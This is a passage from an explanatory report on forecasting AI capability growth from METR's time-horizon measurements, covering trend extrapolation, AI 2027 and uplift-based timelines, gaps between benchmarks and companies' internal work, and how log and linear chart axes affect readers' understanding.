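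This is the strongest evidence for the straight-line argument in general. Trends did break, but not often or badly enough to make the lines useless. Forecasts were not clearly biased up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress tended to be slower than predicted. Forecasts based on longer histories were also better, up to the 16 years the data allowed, which is a reason to be careful about discarding old points when a trend seems to have changed.

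However, the sample makes the method look better than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over their whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which ones to drop.

Their results also suggest wide error margins for AI forecasts, because fast-improving technologies were less predictable. The yearly scatter in log cost was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A time horizon that doubles every 207 days grows by 1.22 log units a year, which would imply a scatter of 0.95. With six years of data and the same allowance for persistent surprises, the typical error would be a factor of nearly 3 after one year and about 40 after five. This is only a rough guide, since time horizons aren't costs and grow faster than anything in the sample. But METR's series has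 had one year of no growth, then two years of about four doublings each, so a scatter of that size isn't far-fetched.

Adding a causal theory to a trend doesn't always improve the forecast. Wright's law relates cost to the total number of units an industry has produced, on the theory that companies learn by making things. A follow-up study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the law predicted only slightly better than a plain trend over time. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed by a similar amount in the same direction. Moore's 1975 breakdown of growth by source was more useful because it identified a source that had run out.

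### A line that was too slow

Extrapolating a straight line can underestimate progress, although critics usually worry about overestimates. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. This was already above the long-run trend, yet by March Cotra thought it was much too low.

That judgement rested partly on Claude Opus 4.6's uncertain 12-hour horizon, but *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra's review of the forecast, also looks at the individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. In November, METR measured GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours on its new suite, well above the median of Cotra's original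 forecast and level with its 80th percentile.

The straight-line argument would have worked better with a different line. Extending the trend from Claude Opus 4.5 to the end of 2026 gives a time horizon of about 18 hours if the doubling time is 207 days, and about 47 hours if it is four months. Both lines were available in January, and the argument included no way to choose between them. Relying on a long history, which worked best for the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, would have favoured the 207-day doubling time.

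Cotra also gives a reason the line might bend upwards. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes one person a year usually consists of many smaller jobs. An AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore make progress on projects of almost any length, with some copies dividing up the work and others doing it. Its time horizon would then rise sharply without a similar increase in ability. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team instead of one person, which would give very long projects a shorter and perhaps more meaningful length.

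## Turning a trend line into a date

To get a date from a trend line, a forecaster picks a threshold, works out how many doublings away it is and multiplies by the doubling time:

months to wait = D·log₂(H/h).

Here D is the doubling time in months, h is the current time horizon and H is the threshold. For a threshold of one working month, H is 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so the threshold was 13.9 times as long, or 3.8 doublings away. At four months per doubling, the horizon reaches the threshold in 15 months, in May 2027. At seven months, it takes 27 months, until spring 2028.

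The table varies one part of the calculation at a time.

| Calculation | Doublings | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours to a working month | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| Starting from 5.3 hours, the low end of the 95% interval | 5.0 | 20 months | 35 months |
| Starting from 66 hours, the high end | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| A working year instead of a month | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months |
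| A working month at 80% success, starting from about 70 minutes | 7.2 | 29 months | 50 months |

An error in the starting horizon shifts every milestone by the same amount. If the true horizon is half the estimate, each milestone arrives one doubling time later. An error in the doubling time matters more the further away the threshold is. An error of one doubling in the starting horizon changes the wait for a working month by 26%. It changes the wait for a century of work, which is 14 doublings away, by only 7%, so that date depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

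The slope may also change. *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, but predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If the time horizon doubles every four months for the first ten months and every seven months after that, it will reach one working month after 19 months.

Later data have narrowed the range. In November 2026, METR put GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, 2.1 doublings short of a working month. Models would reach a working month in mid-2027 at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or in early 2028 at a doubling time of seven months.

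### Measuring past the longest tasks

The 12-hour figure in this calculation was also partly an extrapolation. METR's suite had about 230 tasks in March 2026, none longer than 30 hours, so few results showed where Opus 4.6's success rate fell below 50%. The estimate therefore depended heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, including how it fit tasks that take a few minutes.

METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood, which heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success on an easy task and the model fails, the penalty is −ln 0.001, or 6.9. The penalty for failing a task with even odds is 0.69, a tenth as much. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the curve. Counting all short tasks as successes removes those failures, which is why Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 when METR did this.

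METR also tried curves that handle such failures differently. One capped the success rate at 99.5%, another had much thicker tails, and several smoothed the results without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Several of these curves predicted results on held-out tasks about equally well, so the data gave little reason to prefer one.

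Noise in the human times adds another bias. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. METR warns against taking these figures too literally, because the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

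These corrections change the dates only modestly. Going from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes is a drop of 1.2 doublings, which delays the working month by about five months at the faster pace. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, and the 95% interval that reflects it spans 3.6 doublings, or 15 months at that pace.

But the noise correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so it also lowers the slope. From Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6, the doubling time was 3.1 months. It rises to 3.4 months with the noise correction and to about 3.7 months with the private tasks as well, if the older horizon stays the same.

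### What the threshold stands for

A horizon of 167 hours would mean that a model succeeds half the time on tasks like METR's that take a person a month. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that many people who share the chart go further, implying and often stating outright that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

METR gives two reasons for caution when explaining its measure. The human times are for people with little context, such as new hires or freelancers, and an employee who knows the project would often be faster. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Each order of magnitude is 3.3 doublings, so if models have a horizon a hundredth as long on some kind of work, they are more than two years behind on it if horizons double every four months, and almost four years behind if they double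 every seven.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, define their milestones by what a company would do. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This kind of milestone is closer to what people want to know, but forecasters then have to guess which horizon it corresponds to.

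That guess can move the date by months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive, and cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to four. On a plain exponential starting from Opus 4.6, the two changes bring the milestone forward by 25 months, from late 2031 to September 2029. About 19 of those months come from the shorter doubling time and six from the lower threshold. Kokotajlo's actual median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both dates are earlier than the plain exponential gives because the group's model also allows for shrinking doubling times and for AI speeding up research.

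### Doublings that keep getting shorter

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. It is a story with numerical forecasts in its appendices, as the host of AXRP's *50* (2026) describes it in an interview with Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's creators. In the superexponential version of its time-horizon forecast, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, they take

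D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

altogether, even though there are infinitely many of them. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The curve is a hyperbola of the form C/(T − t)^q, with q equal to ln 2/ln(1/0.9), or about 6.6.

The next table starts both kinds of growth from 12 hours, with a first doubling of four months.

| Threshold | Doublings | Wait with constant doublings | Wait if each is 10% shorter |
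| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working month | 3.8 | 15 months | 13 months |
| Working year | 7.4 | 30 months | 22 months |
| Working century | 14.0 | 56 months | 31 months |
| 100,000 working years | 24.0 | 96 months | 37 months |
| Infinity | – | Never | 40 months |

The shape of the trend hardly affects the date for a working month, but it affects the dates for distant thresholds more than anything else in the calculation. It also makes the choice of threshold less important, since the dates for a century of work and an infinite horizon are only nine months apart. A forecaster who doesn't know which horizon an Automated Coder needs can still get a fairly precise date, but the precision comes from the assumed 10%.

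The starting point also matters less under the 10% rule. If models today had a horizon of one second instead of 12 hours, they would reach the working month about five years later with a constant doubling time of four months, but less than two years later under the 10% rule.

In a long critique in June 2025, the writer titotal objected that *AI 2027* gave little evidence for superexponential growth. The *AI 2027* team accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but continued to give such growth substantial weight for three reasons. First, if an AI ever matches human experts on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, which no exponential can reach. Second, later doublings may require fewer new skills. Someone who can run a one-year project probably needs to learn less to run a two-year one than someone moving from one-hour jobs to two-hour jobs. Third, the doubling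 time had already fallen from seven months to about four.

These arguments support an eventual upward bend much better than they support each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, starting now. A single drop in the doubling time could equally be one break between two straight lines. METR's later data don't clearly show doubling times shrinking steadily either. Horizons doubled about four times in each of the two years before Opus 4.6, whereas under the 10% rule the second four doublings should have taken two thirds as long as the first four. With so few models, this is only weak evidence against the rule.

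The scenario's published curve did run ahead of events. By the end of 2025, it was three doublings above the best measured 80% horizons.

### From horizons to uplift

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that the quantities forecast in the AI 2027 scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. To get new dates, it divided the scenario's timings by that figure. The scenario has AI going from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027, between roughly 21 and 32 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the authors' preliminary figure in July, the same period would run from August 2027 to late 2028. The method assumes that the scenario will stay too fast by the same factor, although its later stages depend on AI speeding up research, which most of the early metrics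 don't measure.

By August, the group had moved away from time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knew which horizon an Automated Coder corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also thought that disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to vastly different predictions. They preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

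Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The doubling time applies to uplift minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The threshold is easier to justify than a horizon of one year, but the starting point is much harder to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April reported a geometric mean of 4, which is probably too high. The forecast date is May 2029 with a starting uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 with 4. Lifland and colleagues also made forecasts from time horizons and from company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging, but the agreement would be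 stronger evidence if the same people hadn't chosen the parameters for all three.

Their final forecasts, which also included their own judgement, were far apart:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

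Three months later, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace changed the forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder, and is reached when a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

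| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Their model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight line through AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extra uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Exponential in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The dates provide little independent confirmation because nearly all of them rest on evidence about one company, and much of that evidence is METR's estimate or employees' reports about themselves. When a model assigns a probability of 4% to an observation, either the model or the observation may be wrong. Restricting the model to runs that match the observed 1.7 assumes that the observation is right. The group reports that its dates move later if it also requires a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, because the uplift must then have grown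 more slowly than in most of the runs.

### Cotra's compounding acceleration

The day after METR's assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubled pace implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves.

First, progress has two sources, better software and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the growth and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to be twice as fast. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

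Second, researchers need compute for experiments as well as time to think. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, in which the two matter about equally:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With compute unchanged, tripling the output requires nine times the labour and doubling it requires four times.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to sustain that pace rises over time. Cotra's rough estimate for late 2026 is a tenfold speed-up of researchers' work, and Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

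Better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner. According to Cotra, naively extrapolating this feedback loop leads to superintelligence within a year. A toy calculation shows why such dates are so early. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the pace doubles again each time models gain what was once a year's worth of progress. The first gain takes six months, the next three months, and the next six weeks, so infinitely many gains fit into 12 months. *AI 2027* uses the same kind of series, but each step takes 10% less time than the last, rather than 50% less. If the pace in the toy calculation rises by only 40% at each step, the total is 21 months, and if it stops rising, the total has no finite limit.

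Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain and had not seen the unredacted METR report. The figure is also sensitive to METR's estimate of the speed-up. If software and compute contribute equally, a speed-up of 1.3, the low end of METR's range, requires only 2.6 times the labour, while a speed-up of 3, the high end, requires 25 times, before any allowance for harder ideas. The third step also weakens the conclusion. If ideas keep getting harder to find, uplift has to keep growing to hold the pace at double and grow even faster for the pace to rise, and the measured doubling doesn't show that uplift will grow this way.

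### Benchmarks and the companies' own work

All these dates depend on the assumption that what researchers measure has some steady relation to real work. Naam tests that assumption by comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures.

| Forecast compared with internal work, at 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon extrapolated from the ECI for matching models | 33× | 41× |
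| *AI 2027*'s original curve | 111× | 114× |
| Horizon extrapolated from the ECI for the whole frontier, 1 September | 133× | 177× |

The frontier estimate was 26.7 hours, so the ratios in the last row imply that the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The gap is about four times as large in the frontier comparison as in the one with matching models, partly because the frontier comparison assumes the companies had models they may not have had. The first row is the fairer comparison for judging how well benchmarks predict internal work.

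Google's data come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. OpenAI published its own in *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' success rate without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

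METR's formula can turn these rates into rough horizons. Placing each band at its geometric midpoint gives a 50% horizon that grew from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16. The 16-minute estimate is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios, but it lies far outside the two bands, so it depends heavily on the assumed curve.

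From these numbers, the gap appears to be mostly one of level at 50% success and one of both level and slope at 80%. Horizons that double every 3.6 months would have grown almost fourfold between March and October. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, while its 80% horizon grew by less than a third. This is why Naam, who uses the 80% horizon, sees a widening gap.

Naam answers the objections that the ECI may be the wrong index to extrapolate from, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. The first would require an error of about 25 ECI points, which corresponds to a factor of 33, or nearly two years of progress at the recent rate. Anthropic's lead can't explain the ratios for matching models, because those compare OpenAI's and Google's models with their own records.

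Impossible tasks are a more serious problem, especially at 80% success. If more than a fifth of the tasks can't be completed as written, no model can succeed at 80% of them, however short they are. The table shows how the rough horizons change when only the tasks that can be completed are counted.

| Assumption | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
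| Every task is possible | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| A fifth of tasks are impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

The second assumption reduces a gap of 33 to about 12 and removes most of the difference in slope. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share, and 20% may be much too high. But the calculation shows that the size of the gap is better established than its growth.

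OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that researchers have been giving agents longer and more complex tasks. If the new tasks are also harder for their length, the models improved more than the success rates did. Success rates also vary by type of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for serving models.

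Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a much smaller gap. It estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies are a half or a third as long as on METR's suite, and finds no sign that the difference is growing rapidly. OpenAI's figures suggest a larger gap even at 50% success, since 2.2 hours is about an eighteenth of GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours. Redwood also finds that horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check are about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and may be more than 100 times as long.

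Dating a forecast therefore means repeating the calculation for the work the forecast is about. If models' time horizon on METR's tasks starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches a working month in mid-2027. If their time horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks starts at the company's figure of 2.2 hours and doubles every five months, it reaches a working month in spring 2029.

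## Drawing the chart for readers

Most people who see a trend chart extend the line by eye or just notice how steep it looks, and the axis scale affects both. In experiments, people have generally read amounts better from a linear axis and compared growth better on a log axis.

### Experiments with log and linear axes

In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents a chart of the country's total COVID-19 deaths. About half saw a linear axis and the rest a log axis. Both groups then had to say in which of two weeks the total had risen more. Another question used an invented disease so that nobody could answer from what they had seen in the news.

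Scientists have trouble with log axes too. *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* (Menge, MacPherson and colleagues, 2018) reports on a survey that received 988 responses from members of the Ecological Society of America. On its overall measure, 93% of respondents read charts with linear axes correctly, compared with 56% for charts with two log axes. An earlier summary, *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers* (2017), gives results for individual questions.

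Two later experiments included tasks that suit a log axis better. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) tested 95 students in Vilnius on invented case numbers for three countries. In *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data* (2024), Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas showed 311 people sets of 20 small charts and asked which chart in each set looked most different. In each set, one curve bent more or less than the others.

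| Task | Source | Correct on linear axes | Correct on log axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In which week did deaths rise more? | Romano and colleagues | 84% | 41% |
| The same question for an invented disease | Romano and colleagues | 92% | 10% |
| Is the change speeding up, steady or slowing? | Menge and colleagues | 91% | 30% |
| Read a value between two labels | *Is my visualization better than yours?* | 86% | 42% |
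| Which country's outbreak will this one resemble? | *Is my visualization better than yours?* | 60% | 96% |
| Find the curve that differs | Robinson and colleagues | 47% | 65% |

The figures for the invented disease follow from the regression that Romano and colleagues report.

Readers often read a log axis as if it were linear. In the Vilnius experiment, a point halfway between the labels 100 and 1,000 stood for about 300, but many students answered 500. On a time-horizon chart, a reader making the same mistake would read the point halfway between one hour and ten hours as five and a half hours instead of 3 hours 10 minutes. The computer science students did no better at first than the language students. *ChartAttack* (2026), which tested people on deliberately misleading charts, found that an inappropriate log scale cut the odds of a correct answer by 88%, compared with 61% for an upside-down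 axis.

The ecologists' results may exaggerate how hard METR's chart is to read, because the chart has only one log axis and their survey didn't test charts of that kind. Menge explains in *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation*, an account of the survey, that there wasn't room to include them.

The evidence mostly favours a log axis when readers need to make predictions. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. A log axis, mathematical knowledge, and a smooth curve in place of scattered points each reduced the error.

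In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of invented epidemics and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. For the two slowest epidemics, the volunteers predicted better with a log axis. For the faster ones, predictions failed most clearly with a linear axis that ran to 10,000 cases, which squashed the first 20 days into the bottom of the chart.

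Romano and colleagues got the opposite result. Their log group predicted an average of 71,250 total deaths for a week after the survey and their linear group 63,429, while the true figure was 54,256. Much of this is probably because deaths were no longer growing exponentially and the total was rising in nearly a straight line, which is easy to extend on a linear axis. A reader who commented on the team's own summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), pointed to another cause, the lack of a label between 10,000 and 100,000 on the log axis. Someone who marked the right spot but read that gap as linear would have answered about 76,000.

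Evidence on whether the axis also changes people's opinions is mixed. Romano and colleagues found that people who saw the log axis worried less about the health crisis. In *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, Ryan and Evers (2020) also found less concern, along with less support for policy interventions. But in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) found essentially no difference among 2,500 Canadians, even between those who saw a chart and those who saw none. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds or had seen both kinds of chart. Romano and colleagues reply that the Canadian survey's broad questions could have missed narrower effects. The survey didn't test whether people could read the charts, so it doesn't contradict the findings on comprehension.

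### Two opposite errors

A log axis makes it easy to miss how large the latest gains are. A time-horizon chart that runs from GPT-2's two seconds to Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours covers 14.4 doublings. Each doubling takes up 7% of the height, though the first adds two seconds and the last adds six hours.

A linear axis makes steady exponential growth look like a sudden take-off, and the date when it appears to start depends on where the chart ends. The table compares two charts of a series that doubles every year, one ending at year 5 and the other at year 10. The vertical axis of each chart ends at the last value plotted.

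| Year | Value | Height on the chart to year 5 | Height on the chart to year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 13% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 16 | 50% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 32 | 100% | 3% |
| 6 | 64 | – | 6% |
| 7 | 128 | – | 13% |
| 8 | 256 | – | 25% |
| 9 | 512 | – | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | – | 100% |

On the shorter chart, growth seems to take off around year 3. On the longer one, everything up to year 5 lies in the bottom 3% of the chart, and growth seems to take off around year 8, but the growth rate did not change in either year. A point n doublings before the end sits at 2^(−n) of the full height, so the curve passes a tenth of the height 3.3 doublings before the last point, wherever the chart ends. If horizons double every four months, growth always seems to take off about 13 months before the last point.

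The same thing happens with METR's data. The 39-minute horizon of o1 is more than a third of the way up a linear chart that ends with o3, but only a twentieth of the way up one that ends with Opus 4.6. If the second chart is 20 centimetres tall, GPT-2 and GPT-4 are about a millimetre apart, although GPT-4's four-minute horizon is 120 times as long as GPT-2's two-second horizon.

A real change of pace is easier to see on a log axis, where growth at a constant rate appears as a straight line. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's explainer for policymakers, switches to a log axis to show the faster growth since 2024. The lineup experiment gives this choice some support, because people noticed slight differences in curvature better on a log axis. The one exception was a moderately curved series among nearly straight ones, which they found more easily on the linear axis.

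### How people have misread METR's chart

METR's chart is available with either axis, and Fox's explainer shows both. But many documented misreadings are about what the numbers mean rather than the shape of the curve. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists have used the chart to claim that human-level AI is close, while people worried about safety have used it as evidence of a coming catastrophe. It quotes MIT Technology Review's description of the chart as "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The journalist Derek Thompson quotes a METR employee who also thinks people are "reading too much into the graph".

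Some descriptions of the 50% horizon are wrong because they shorten its definition. A dashboard by Dror Poleg correctly gives the success rate as 50% but says the chart shows work that AI can complete "reliably", even though a model fails about half the time on tasks of that length. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, but a model can sometimes complete longer ones.

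A chart can also mislead readers by using the wrong units. McCreary's interactive version of the chart gives GPT-5 a horizon of 137 hours instead of 137 minutes. The figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 are also about 60 times too high, so the slope looks right and doesn't reveal the mistake. But with the seven-month doubling time McCreary uses, every milestone comes almost three and a half years too early.

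Newsroom America writes that the original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, which was in fact METR's later estimate.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis blame METR's publicity for part of the confusion. They praise most of the technical report for its careful qualifications but say that METR left these out of its blog and tweets. Other people then extended the result from software to nearly all thinking, and one predicted that within 12 months AI would do reasonable work on most messy tasks that take over an hour. The version of the chart that spread online also labeled heights on the vertical axis with everyday tasks, such as finding a fact on the web at 11 minutes. Marcus and Davis object that such a task can take almost any length of time. They also reject the whole vertical axis, which is a larger claim, but they are right about the labels. A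 task named beside a model's point suggests that the model has mastered that kind of task.

METR corrects many of these misreadings in a Q&A. For example, it explains that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate every job, partly because METR's tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work and AI does worse on messier ones. It also explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since many people could work on them at once. Someone who sees only a screenshot of the chart won't see these answers, so the most important ones belong on the chart itself. An axis title such as "human time for software tasks the AI completes half the time" would prevent several of the errors above.

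### What to put on the chart

Tick labels on a log axis should show actual values, including some between the powers of ten. Calling Bullshit, a website about misleading uses of data, warns that a reader who misses the word "log" in a title will completely misread an axis labelled with logarithms. In the Vilnius experiment, adding labels, gridlines and a short explanation raised the share of correct answers to the value-reading question from 35% to 89% among computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among language students. The students had already answered the same questions once, so practice may account for some of the gain.

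Labels in weeks or months also need a definition. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and a seven-month doubling time, Fox expects AI to complete week-long tasks in 2028. That date fits a week of 168 hours. With a working week of 40 hours, the same trend reaches week-long tasks in early 2027.

Placing a linear chart beside a log chart lets readers see the size of the gains on the first and the growth rate on the second. Romano and colleagues recommend this if a publisher doesn't want to use a linear axis alone. They didn't test the combination, though, and had expected people to rely on the linear chart and ignore the log one. A short caption under each chart could help readers look for the hours gained on the linear one and a change in slope on the log one.

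Each point needs its interval, because the newest points attract the most attention and are often the least certain. The interval also changes how a linear chart looks. Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a linear axis that includes all of it puts the 12-hour estimate only 18% of the way up. Without the interval, the same point can be at the top of the chart. The caption should add that many errors are shared between models, because readers may otherwise assume from wide intervals that the slope is equally uncertain.

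The fitted part of the trend line should be solid and the extension dashed, so readers can see where the evidence stops. The fitting period and doubling time should be written beside the line, so readers are less likely to confuse a seven-month doubling time with a four-month one. Ciccione and colleagues found that a smooth curve helps people recognise exponential growth but can also make scattered data look more regular than they are, so the data points should remain visible. Shading the region above 16 hours would show where METR's older suite stops giving reliable measurements.

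Finally, the chart should list the models it leaves out and the reason for each. METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and names Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a horizon. It added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, then no other model through at least September. Without the list, a reader could mistake a gap in the measurements for a pause in AI progress.
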